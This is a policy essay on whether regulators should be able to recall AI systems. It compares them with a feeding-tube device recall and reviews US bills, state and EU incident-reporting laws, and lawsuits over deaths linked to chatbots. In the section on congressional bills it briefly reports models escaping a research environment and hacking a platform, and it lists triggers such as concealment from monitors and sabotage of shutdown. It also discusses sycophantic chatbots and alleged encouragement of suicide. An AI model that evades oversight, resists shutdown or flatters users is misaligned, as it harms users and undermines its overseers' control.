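- **Children who lie about their age.** The duty would fall on the company, which would have to exclude minors by default. A platform without age checks would be breaking the rule whether or not a particular child got in.
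- **Free speech.** Bernstein argues that flattery and simulated attachment are functions of a product, and that courts can treat them as defective design. Her main examples are a federal case against Character AI and a jury verdict in 2026 against Meta and YouTube. Both come from trial courts, so higher courts could still disagree.

### Age limits as recalls

A full approval system would take years to build, so Bernstein looks for something legislators could pass now. The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would bar minors from bots that simulate human relationships. A New York bill has the same aim and also lists unsafe features, such as emotional appeals and keeping personal information in memory. Critics call these bills bans, but Bernstein considers them recalls because they would remove an unsafe product from the market for children until its maker redesigns it, and would not affect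 customer-service or travel bots. She excludes bills that allow access with a parent's consent, since some children would keep their companions. eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls* reports that the CHATBOT Act, which four senators introduced in April 2026, relies on parental controls, so she would presumably exclude it too.

Calling the GUARD Act a recall stretches the term considerably. An FDA recall concerns particular products, but the GUARD Act would cover every companion bot, including those that have never harmed anybody. The equivalent in the feeding-tube case would have been to withdraw all three guidance systems from a whole group of patients, regardless of each system's record. The ordinary word is "ban", and Bernstein herself used it at the Brookings webinar. When the moderator asked for the one rule she would impose by the next morning, she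 said "ban on AI companions for minors". West and Gerke also chose age limits.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Children's Toy Safety Act* (2026) is a plainer example of a category ban. It would ban making, importing or selling any children's toy that contains an AI chatbot, whether or not the toy is safe, starting 180 days after it became law. It contains nothing about the toys families already own. A recall is almost the reverse, because it deals with a faulty product that people already have.

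A supporter can reasonably reply that the fault may lie in a design the whole industry shares. If simulated attachment is the problem, recalling one bot would punish one company and send its users to another. Bernstein said at the webinar that users already switch platforms when they find guardrails on the one they use. The New York bill fits this reply better than the GUARD Act does because it names the features that make a companion unsafe. A company could remove those features and know what it had corrected.

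Some opponents of age limits might prefer a real recall. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) rejects age verification and blanket bans and asks for targeted safeguards against documented harms. An order to correct a demonstrated fault in one chatbot is much closer to that approach than the GUARD Act is.

Even though a recalled product can return, a recall could also last as long as a ban for some harms. A developer might show within weeks that its bot no longer encourages self-harm. But Bernstein would also require it to show that the bot doesn't disrupt children's social development, and she says elsewhere in the brief that the full consequences may not be visible for years. She would let companies test withdrawn products on a limited basis, and a supporter could add that uncertainty about children should count against the seller.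 Legislators would still need to say what result would be enough, and after how long.

Bernstein's argument for acting quickly applies whatever the bills are called. Adults have already reacted with great distress when companies changed the personalities of their AI companions, and a child who has confided in the same bot for years may find giving it up even harder. If she is right about the harm, waiting for better evidence makes the eventual correction more painful.

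### What a rarely used power achieves

Bernstein writes that the existence of the FDA's recall authority "is what drives voluntary compliance". The statute and regulations she cites establish that the power exists, but not that it causes companies to act. Companies have other reasons to recall a dangerous device, since injured patients can sue, hospitals can stop buying, and the FDA has other legal powers. She doesn't compare recalls before and after Congress created the recall power in 1990, which would be better evidence.

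AI companies have withdrawn products without the threat of a mandatory recall in the United States. Meta launched Galactica, a language model for scientists, on 15 November 2022 and took it down three days later, after users showed that it invented papers and confidently made false claims about bears in space. Midjourney, an image generator, suspended its free trials after people used it to make deceptive pictures of public figures. Bernstein's notes include a newspaper report from November 2025 that Character AI was barring teenagers from its companions. This counts against her claim that no company can safely move first.

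These withdrawals don't prove that public pressure is enough. Galactica had barely launched, and Midjourney gave up only free trials. Character AI acted about a year after parents sued it over a teenager's suicide. A company whose revenue depends on users' attachment will probably resist for longer. Italy's data protection authority got more specific results with an order. It objected to how OpenAI handled personal data and to the lack of age checks, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored the service after meeting the authority's requirements, which included publishing a privacy policy and letting users exercise their data rights.

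A simpler argument for the power doesn't depend on Bernstein's claim about causes. Even if most companies would correct their products anyway, a regulator needs some way to deal with one that refuses. The number of recall orders is a poor measure of the power's value, just as a hospital can't judge its emergency generator by how rarely it runs. But the Philips case shows that an agency might not use the power it has.

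### Recalls for ethical and social harm

An academic paper that predates the EU's AI Act argues for allowing recalls on much wider grounds than health. It counts the cases of Galactica, Midjourney and the Italian suspension as recalls already, and defines the recall of an AI system as any action meant to avoid harm by temporarily or permanently preventing the use of a faulty system. This definition is broader than the FDA's because no law has to have been broken, but narrower because people have to stop using the product. Most of what Avanos did wouldn't qualify, since hospitals kept using the Cortrak 2 with a new label.

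The test borrows an idea from self-driving cars. Engineers specify the conditions in which a car may drive itself, such as rain of up to 8 mm an hour, and it should not operate outside them. The ethical version sets limits based on the norms of the field in which people use the system. Scientists expect to be able to check one another's claims. Galactica fabricated references, which made that impossible, so it was outside its limits and Meta should have recalled it. Supporters of this approach think it is more practical than building ethics into a system from the start. They argue that it is hard to design a fair system, but easier to see when a running system is treating people unfairly.

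Applied strictly, the test would justify far too many recalls. Language models in general can invent references, so if one breach were enough, they would all have been taken off the market. Norms also vary between fields and countries, as the argument's proponents admit, so a system might be recalled in one place and not in another. A supporter could narrow the test by asking what the developer promised. Meta promoted Galactica as an aid to scientific work, so false references undermined its main purpose. Corpak had likewise promised that the Cortrak 2 could confirm a tube's position. An invented citation from a general chatbot that warns about such errors is a less obvious ground for recall, though it may harm a student who believes it just as much.

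### Recall powers before Congress

Two House bills from July 2026 would give the federal government something close to a recall power over the largest AI systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July as H.R. 9917. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed research environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an AI platform, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The other bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat.

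| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | An incident has occurred: at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage from unintended conduct, loss of control, concealment from a monitor, or sabotage of a shutdown | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds |
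| Systems covered | Those that cost over $100 million in computing power to develop, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from them | General-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| How long an order lasts | No set limit | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable on a new finding |
| Maximum civil penalty for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day |

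The Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. The department would also consider requiring milder measures, including slowing a system down, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. After an incident, the department could order any proportionate action. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would have to verify compliance by audit, inspection or similar means, whereas the FDA has no such duty for a voluntary recall. An appeal wouldn't suspend the order, and the company would lose the appeal if the department didn't answer within five days.

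The bill sets no conditions under which the department must lift an order, so it lacks the part of Bernstein's plan that lets a product return. The FRONTIER Act is much closer to her plan. Each order would have to list the criteria for lifting it and describe any correction that would remove the danger. The Commerce Secretary would have to lift the order once the company met those criteria, and would have 14 days to answer a request to lift it. An order could cover only some users or uses, and would normally extend to modified versions of the model.

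The company could ask for a hearing, at which the government would have to justify its provisional order. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, no other federal official could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk by any other route.

Neither bill is designed for the kind of harm that led to the Cortrak recall. The 23 deaths reported with the device happened over about seven years, so they wouldn't meet the FRONTIER Act's single-incident test. It's unclear whether separate deaths would count together toward the Kill Switch Act's threshold of ten. The suicides that worry Bernstein also happen one at a time. A lawyer might argue that an AI companion urging a user to die was pursuing a goal its developer never intended. That could count as loss of control under the Kill Switch Act, which requires no minimum number of deaths in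 such cases. The $500 million revenue threshold would still exclude smaller companion services. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to pass their own laws protecting minors from AI.

In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted a separate plan that would place a duty of care on AI companies, give the government power to block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that by 1 October a Republican objection had stopped another AI safety bill, from Senator Mark Warner.

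Limits on children's use of AI have moved through Congress more easily. A Senate bill to restrict AI chatbots for children cleared its committee by 22 votes to none, eWeek reported. In mid-November senators still hoped to attach online safety measures to the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). LegiScan lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027.

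## The case against using device recall as the model

For ten years, the Cortrak 2's label said the device could confirm a feeding tube's position. One possible lesson is that the FDA should have demanded evidence before clearing that claim in 2012. Another is that somebody should have been tracking results in hospitals all along. A third is that hospitals were right to keep their machines, and that regulators should generally prefer small fixes to withdrawals. People make each of these arguments about AI. Most are defending another policy and say little about recalls, but each policy could achieve much of what supporters want from a recall power.

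### Review before release

A regulator has the most power over a company that still needs its permission to sell. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (AI Now Institute, 2024), which draws on a workshop of former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists, makes this point mainly about medicines. A drug company can't sell a new drug until it satisfies the FDA, so it produces the evidence the agency wants. Once the drug is on sale, the company earns money while the two sides argue. After that point, the AI Now Institute sees "a significant drop" in the FDA's ability to act and in its record of success.

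Other countries approved thalidomide for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects. The FDA refused to approve it. A recall can stop further sales of such a drug, but it can't help the children whom the drug has already harmed.

Most AI systems reach the American public without any standard evaluation. Enforcement therefore tends to begin with a news story, a whistleblower or an outside audit, and often comes too late to repair the damage. An approval system would make a company show that its product is safe and that it works before releasing it. The AI Now Institute stresses proof that the product works, because regulators can't weigh harms against benefits that nobody has measured.

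The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British paper based on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts, contains more detailed proposals. It covers foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. It rates them at least as complex as the FDA's Class III devices (the riskiest class) and more novel. Developers would have to notify regulators before large training runs, document their data and get approval before release, with outside auditors checking their evidence. Some high-risk applications would need a second approval.

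The two institutes disagree about where review would work. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants the main review to happen at the foundation model, because a fault there can spread to every product built on it. The AI Now Institute thinks the FDA's methods suit foundation models poorly. Reviewers can test a cancer drug against an agreed result, such as a smaller tumour, but they can't list everything people will do with a general model. AI Now would use FDA-style review for finished applications and look to financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, for foundation models. The Ada Lovelace Institute concedes that the FDA mostly assesses devices in narrow contexts and that regulators may need to monitor foundation models more closely after release.

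The AI Now Institute also has doubts about copying the FDA at all. It takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency, and it calls an "FDA for AI" a "blunt metaphor". The FDA gets part of its funding from the companies it reviews, and people move between the agency and the industry. Approval could turn into box-ticking. It's unclear which companies would have to apply, since a rule covering every company that develops AI for its own use would count Walmart as an AI company. The Ada Lovelace Institute adds that the cost of compliance could favour large developers.

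Reviewers may not know what to ask for, either. According to the legal news service Law360, when FDA staff asked an advisory committee to consider a hypothetical chatbot that doctors could prescribe to depressed children, the 11 members were silent. The chair, Ami Bhatt of the American College of Cardiology, said, "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say."

In July 2024 the AI Now Institute thought any review before release looked like "a distant prospect" in the United States. Congress still hasn't required the kind of review the two institutes describe, but Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator to vet models for safety, with input from industry. FINRA is the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government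 supervision, so a regulator modeled on it would be especially open to the worry about industry influence.

The FDA is also working out how to review medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. It published a discussion paper this year and had received hundreds of comments by November (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Some lawyers doubt that the agency has authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

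A supporter of recall can accept most of this argument. Bernstein puts recall first because approval before release does nothing about systems already in use. Reviewers also miss problems, as the many serious recalls of approved high-risk devices show. The Ada Lovelace Institute itself wants something close to a recall power, with rules that would force developers, businesses that use their models, and hosting sites such as Hugging Face to restrict, suspend or retire a model that proves harmful.

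The objection about bargaining power is harder to answer. A drug company has reason not to resist the FDA over one product because it will need the agency's approval for the next. An AI developer that needs no approval has less to lose by resisting. A recall power would therefore probably work less well for AI than for medical products, unless the penalties for defiance were very large.

### Monitoring systems in use

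Testing before sale has another weakness when a product doesn't behave the same way every time. The Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* is about medical AI that can give different outputs for identical inputs, such as the same mammogram. Some systems vary by design, such as language models, which usually choose the next word partly at random from the most likely candidates. Others change because they keep learning from new data.

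Differences in patients, procedures and staff training can also make results vary between hospitals. This may be the best reason to prefer monitoring to recall. If a system that predicts sepsis fails in one hospital and works in ten others, recalling every copy would be the wrong response. The Paragon Health Institute proposes extra checks only for systems that are both unpredictable and reasonably likely to hurt someone, and would leave the rest to hospitals' existing safety reporting.

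The manufacturer, working with the hospital, would revalidate systems that keep learning by repeating the tests it ran for the FDA's review, using the same data and pass marks. It would do this one, three, six and twelve months after installation, and then every year. This takes fairly little work because experts have already worked out the correct answers for the test data.

Systems that are unpredictable by design would need continuous monitoring of real cases. Hospitals would count false alarms and missed diagnoses. For language models, they would also count unintelligible or irrelevant answers, false statements and citations of nonexistent sources. Software would turn each hospital's records into anonymous totals and send them to a shared registry. Hospitals and the manufacturer could then see whether a problem was local or general, perhaps before it injured anyone.

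The scheme would be voluntary. Hospitals and manufacturers would review bad trends first and report to the FDA only those that seemed to come from the device. The Paragon Health Institute wants to avoid overwhelming the agency with alerts about local problems, and points out that the FDA lacks the staff and money to do the monitoring itself.

Robert Kim, who researches law and computer science at Ohio State University, casts doubt on part of this plan in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (2026). Kim writes that all current medical AI models are "locked", meaning that they stop learning when training ends. If so, scheduled retests would catch little in the models now on the market, although retesting after each update would be useful. Old test data also can't show that a hospital's patients have changed. The plan lets hospitals add their own data, but that would take away much of the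 saving.

Kim mainly argues that device law doesn't suit medical AI at all. The FDA's rules depend on reviewers being able to judge a device from its design. A catheter's width and flow rate show where in the body doctors can safely use it. The structure of a neural network reveals almost nothing about what it does, and engineers have used the same type of network to recognise speech and to sort particle collisions. Yet 96 percent of the 1,247 AI devices on the FDA's list reached the market because the agency found them "substantially equivalent" to an earlier device, which didn't have to use AI. Kim cites a review of 86 AI systems for reading medical scans, in which 70 performed worse on data that hadn't been used to develop them. A few lost more than 20 percent of their accuracy.

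Despite these findings, Kim doesn't support the monitoring plan. Kim thinks the FDA has a poor record of following up devices after sale, calls its adverse event reports incomplete and inaccurate, and wants real-world testing before sale. In Kim's view, Congress could require a new AI device to perform as well as the older one on new data, or the FDA could regulate medical AI as it does drugs, whose effects researchers also have to discover by trial. In the long run, Kim favours a new centre within the agency.

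The argument also complicates recalls, because it makes the FDA's shortcut of reusing an earlier hazard evaluation for a similar defect less reliable. Two neural networks with the same design and training data may still behave differently, so a fault in one is weak evidence that the other has it. Investigators would often have to test each model separately.

Supporters of recall can reply that somebody still has to fix the problems that monitoring finds. The Paragon Health Institute's plan includes no power to make a manufacturer act, and the manufacturers with the worst products have the least reason to volunteer. Letting companies see bad results first is also risky, as the Philips case showed. But a shared registry could count how often staff use a device without trouble, which the Cortrak reports did not show. That count would make a recall decision much easier to defend. Kim's reforms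 would change how AI gets onto the market, but regulators would still need a way to remove bad systems.

### Narrower remedies for products with many uses

The Cortrak 2 only guides the placement of feeding tubes, but the same person may use a general chatbot to check a contract and to talk through a bad day. Withdrawing the chatbot over one fault would take away many uses that the fault doesn't affect.

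The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes a similar argument about companion bots and children. It argues against bans and doesn't discuss recalls as such, but its objection matters here because Bernstein counts the proposed bans as recalls. ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* cites a survey in which 72 percent of young people had tried an AI companion. Most regarded it as a tool, but many used it for advice, emotional support or practising social skills. A companion is available at any hour, including when a child has nobody else to talk to.

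Bans meant for children also affect adults, because a service has to check everyone's age to keep children out, and some adults would have to reveal who they are. Definitions can also be too broad. The CHAT Act, a Senate bill about companion chatbots, would have covered ChatGPT and Siri. Its sponsor introduced a new version in July 2026 that sorts chatbots into tiers, which Ambrose welcomes.

Ambrose would rather give parents more control. They could mark a child's phone or tablet once, when setting it up, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the mark. Parents could also limit how long a child spends with a bot, how much it flatters the child, and how much it rewards the child for coming back. Ambrose supports rules requiring chatbots to refer users who show signs of suicidal thinking to a crisis service, and wants industry to develop shared standards. Meta already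 keeps teenagers away from its AI characters unless a parent agrees, and OpenAI estimates users' ages and adjusts its models' behaviour.

The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) defends the intended-use test. The FDA regulates the apps Rejoyn and DaylightRx as devices because their makers claim they treat mental health conditions. Reason argues that chatbots without such claims are "wellness apps" and belong outside device law.

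This objection is much stronger against removal than against correction. Device law already limits removals that would do patients more harm than good. Hospitals kept their Cortrak machines, and a regulator could order a chatbot company to add a crisis referral or make its bot less flattering while people kept using it. The remedies on Ambrose's list could therefore serve as corrections in a recall. The disagreement is over whether a regulator should be able to impose them on a particular company after something has gone wrong.

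Ambrose also objects to comparing chatbots with cigarettes. Every brand of cigarette contains the same harmful chemicals, but chatbots differ, so lawmakers shouldn't treat all chatbots alike. That is a good argument against banning the whole category, but it also supports recalls, which deal with one product at a time.

The evidence of benefit is weaker than the survey suggests, because people who try a companion don't necessarily benefit from it. Ambrose acknowledges that researchers know little about how companions affect people and asks Congress to fund more studies. Ambrose also cites a study in *Science* in which users preferred flattering models even when the models gave bad advice, and concludes that users and parents should decide how much flattery they want. But users' preference for flattery also supports Bernstein's argument that no company can safely remove such a feature alone.

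A test based on claims can also miss health claims that a company keeps out of its advertising but its product makes in conversation. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026, alleging that one of its chatbots had posed as a licensed medical professional.

### Company corrections and lawsuits

Some opponents of a recall power would say that AI companies already have the means and the motive to correct their own systems. The best practical reason to let them is speed, because software needs constant updates and waiting for permission each time would leave known faults in place. The FDA already lets the maker of an AI device describe future updates in its original application and install them later without applying again. Industry generally likes this arrangement, according to Kim, who is less sure about it. Retraining even the last layer of a model from a different random starting point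 can change its accuracy by tens of percentage points.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device manufacturers and foundation model developers, also raises concerns about investment. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging a device's risk by how independently it acts and how much a wrong output would matter. It warns that a poorly calibrated framework could keep useful tools from patients, discourage investment and hand the lead in medical AI to other countries. The warning covers errors "in either direction", so it applies to rules that are too lax as well as too strict.

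A device recall doesn't normally make a company wait before acting, and Avanos didn't wait. It mainly adds a report to the agency, a public record and the possibility of an outside check, which are useful if a company's fix might cause new faults. These also take time and money, and an AI company that changes its product every week would have far more to report than Avanos did. A workable rule would have to exempt routine improvements, as the FDA does with enhancements.

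The Paragon Health Institute argues that manufacturers will join its monitoring scheme partly because they fear lawsuits. Under the learned intermediary rule, a device maker can often defend itself by showing that it explained the risks to a doctor, who then chose the device for the patient. The institute expects this defense to fail for many complex AI systems, because a doctor who can't tell how a system reaches its answers can't fully judge the risk. That would leave the manufacturer more exposed to liability. Lawsuits can also bring a company's internal documents to light, and an injured person can sue without waiting for an agency to act.

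Suing an AI company is difficult, though. The AI Now Institute says it is hard to establish who is liable and to prove that the AI caused the harm. It also says regulators' fines are often just "a budget line" for the largest technology firms. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) observes that plaintiffs have had little success against technology companies, and proposes licensing AI engineers instead. The 2026 jury verdict against Meta and YouTube suggests that plaintiffs' chances may be improving. Even when plaintiffs win, they usually receive money, and the company changes the product only if it expects more claims.

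The Paragon Health Institute also suggests reducing the liability of companies that take part in monitoring. That might persuade more companies to join, but it would weaken the fear of lawsuits that is supposed to keep them careful. Liability works better alongside recall, because it can compensate people harmed before a recall.

### Where the two sides part

Regulators could combine all of these policies, and few of the critics rule out ever withdrawing a dangerous system. How much to rely on recall depends on four narrower questions.

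One objection is that a regulator has to decide whether an AI system contributed to a death or injury that the user's actions, an illness or a hospital's own procedures might explain. If reports from the field can rarely settle this, the case for testing before release is much stronger.

The sides also disagree about what counts as a defect. Avanos could delete a claim from the Cortrak's label, but the defect is harder to identify in a chatbot that sometimes flatters its users, especially if they like the flattery. Ambrose cites research by the AI company Anthropic that found flattery in 9 percent of its chatbot's answers, but nobody has set a rate at which flattery becomes a defect.

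Correcting an AI system is an attractive alternative to removing it only if the developer can fix one behaviour without making others worse and deliver the fix to every copy in use.

The last question is who makes the final decision when a company and a regulator disagree about withdrawing a system. Whoever decides must answer for both the harm of keeping it in use and what users lose if it is withdrawn.

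## Whether reports of harm show that an AI system caused it

The reports behind the Cortrak recall are good evidence by the standards of product safety. Each one names a device, an X-ray can usually confirm the injury, and sometimes a recording of the operator's screen survives. But as the FDA acknowledged in 2018, the reports can't show whether the device is safer than blind placement. An investigator examining harm attributed to a chatbot usually starts with much less evidence.

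### What the feeding-tube reports contain

Bourgault, Aguirre and Ibrahim (2017), in *Cortrak-Assisted Feeding Tube Insertion*, found 54 injuries and deaths involving the Cortrak in the FDA's MAUDE database between January 2006 and February 2016. In 98 percent of these events the tube had entered a lung, and 17 percent of those lung placements, about nine, ended in death. The most common complication was a collapsed lung. Clinicians had failed to recognise the lung placement in 89 percent of the insertion tracings reviewed, although it was apparently visible on the screen.

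*Intrapulmonary Feeding Tube Placements While Using an Electromagnetic Placement Device* (Metheny, Taylor and Meert, 2023), a later review of electromagnetic guidance devices in general, found 62 reports from 2019 to 2021 of tubes in the lung, 10 of them fatal. Staff had pumped feed into the lung in 11 cases. The reports cited user error only six times, but the reviewers thought it was implicit in most of the others. The reports described follow-up X-rays for 28 of the misplaced tubes. Those X-rays identified 23 of the misplacements, so the second check that many hospitals rely on can fail too.

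The two reviews show reports rising from about five a year to about 21, but this doesn't mean the device became four times as dangerous. Hospitals may have placed more tubes, the second search covered more than one brand, and the FDA's 2018 warning letter probably prompted people to report. Some reports also describe the same patient. *Update on Effectiveness of an Electromagnetic Feeding Tube–Placement Device* (Metheny and Meert, 2017) found 34 cases from 2013 to 2015, but 25 after removing duplicates.

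The 89 percent figure is just as easy to misread. A nurse who sees the line veer towards a lung and pulls the tube out has no injury to report, so most MAUDE reports describe cases in which somebody missed the warning. To find out how often operators miss it, researchers have to count the successes as well. *Pneumothoraces Prevented With Use of Electromagnetic Device to Place Feeding Tubes* (Bourgault, Powers and Aguirre, 2020) does this by pooling published studies. Tubes entered the airway 209 times, and operators recognised 202 of these placements on the screen. Three patients in 17,039 insertions had a collapsed lung. Blind placement causes a collapsed lung or pneumonia in about one patient in 200, so by this comparison the device looks very safe.

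Published studies have their own bias, because a hospital that studies a device probably has staff who are good at using it. *Integrated real-time imaging system, 'IRIS', Kangaroo feeding tube* (Taylor, Sayer and colleagues, 2021) compares how often a tube stays in the lung undetected. The rate is 0.01 percent for blind placement, 0.006 percent for electromagnetic guidance in hospitals that use it often, and 0.35 percent, or 35 times the blind rate, in hospitals that use it rarely. Whether the device is safer than blind placement could therefore depend on how often a hospital uses it. This would be hard to detect in MAUDE, because its reports seldom describe the operator's training.

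Attributing harm to user error can also hide a fault in the instructions. *Undetected Cortrak tube misplacements in the United Kingdom 2010–17* (Taylor, Allan and Clemente, 2019) used three methods to reinterpret seven of the eight British traces in which staff had missed a misplaced tube and fed the patient. The manufacturer's guidance did not consistently separate the dangerous traces from safe ones, so a nurse could have followed it and still missed a misplaced tube. A method based on the bends of the gut flagged every lung placement but missed a tube in the abdominal cavity. Seven traces are too few to settle which method is best. The audit also found that hospitals stored traces inconsistently, a problem that Avanos tried to reduce when it retired the anonymous mode.

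### Missing and late reports

Many events never reach a database. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pools surveys of health professionals about harm from medical devices. About 45 percent said they had come across such an event, and about 17 percent said they had ever reported one. The two figures come from different sets of surveys, and results varied widely between surveys, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most health professionals who see a device harm someone don't report it.

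Manufacturers often miss their 30-day reporting deadline. A study in *The BMJ* examined 4.4 million manufacturer reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. According to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, 71 percent arrived on time, 4.5 percent were up to about six months late, and 9.1 percent arrived more than 180 days after the manufacturer learned of the event. The late reports included 1,004 deaths.

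BMJ Group's own figures show that roughly 600,000 reports missed the deadline, about half of the more than 1.2 million it claims. For another 685,000, the manufacturer's date was missing or invalid, so nobody can tell whether they were late. Late reports were more common for the riskiest class of devices (22.4 percent) than for the least risky (6.9 percent), even though timely warnings matter most for the riskiest devices.

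Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. BD, which makes infusion pumps, was among the companies with the most late reports, and told MedTech Dive that they were based on observations from an FDA inspection in March 2020. If one inspection can produce a large batch of old reports, a sudden rise in the database may reflect a company clearing its backlog. A regulator who watches only the monthly count could mistake that rise for a new fault, or a lack of reports for safety.

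### What AI developers must report

Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have written laws that require AI incidents to be reported. The two American laws cover nearly the same things, and neither is designed for harm to one person at a time.

State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

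- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

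The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same list. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

One death can be enough under the categories for stolen weights and for loss of control, since neither sets a minimum number of victims. But if a user dies by suicide after a chatbot encouraged it, that isn't loss of control on an ordinary reading, because the developer could have stopped the chatbot at any moment. A lawyer could argue for a wider reading, since the definitions in the two laws don't explain what "loss of control" means. A cautious developer might report such a death anyway, but one that didn't would have a good defence.

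European law is much broader. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to any of several harms, including a person's death or serious harm to a person's health. The law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces the current text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under this definition, a single user's suicide would count if the system contributed to it.

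The European rules require two groups of companies to report. The first is providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models. They must tell the EU's AI Office about serious incidents "without undue delay". *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, explains that a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for this. When someone has died, a reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to start the deadline, even without proof.

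The other group, providers of high-risk AI systems such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, reports to national authorities, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). The European Commission expected this duty to begin in August 2026. The EU has since postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), so the duty probably has little practical effect before those dates.

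| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Does one user's death count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only after loss of control or interference with the weights |
| RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | As in California |
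| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 10 days for a death under the voluntary code | Yes, even if the link is indirect |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of those systems | National authorities | 10 days for a death | Yes, even if the link is indirect |

The European code resembles the EU's rules for medical devices, under which a manufacturer also has 10 days to report a death and 15 for most other serious incidents. According to *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, China allows device makers 24 hours to report a death, and the United States allows them 30 days. On paper, American AI developers therefore have less time to report the incidents the state laws cover than American device makers have to report theirs.

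The European code also requires more useful reports. A provider must describe the chain of events, the evidence that the model was involved and what it plans to do. Later it must add a root cause analysis, including the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed or that someone bypassed. It must also include related patterns from its monitoring, such as near misses, which MAUDE lacked for the feeding tubes. Near misses could show how often a safeguard worked as well as how often it failed.

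Outside researchers would learn little from the AI incident reports made to California and New York. Both states exempt the reports from public-records laws and will publish only anonymised totals, California from January 2027 and New York from January 2028. Bourgault and Metheny could do their reviews because anyone can search the FDA's MAUDE database. Nobody could do the same for AI incidents in either state unless the developers or the states released more.

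All these rules also depend on the developer learning of an incident. A hospital knows when its patient dies, but a chatbot company sees only that an account is no longer being used, and may first hear of the death from a relative, a journalist or a lawyer.

### The lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots

Much of what the public knows about such deaths comes from lawsuits. A complaint is one side's account, and the families' claims below are allegations.

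Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that a companion bot had drawn him into an intense romantic relationship and that the company had failed to protect him when he talked about killing himself. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of her claims to go ahead. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and others brought by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, so no jury will decide whether the bot caused Sewell's death.

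Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer to the lawsuit that November. It argued that Adam had misused the product, that he had already been at risk for years, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

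Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in California in November 2025, four of them over suicides. The next month the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman from Connecticut, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Her son had killed her and then himself, and the estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions about her.

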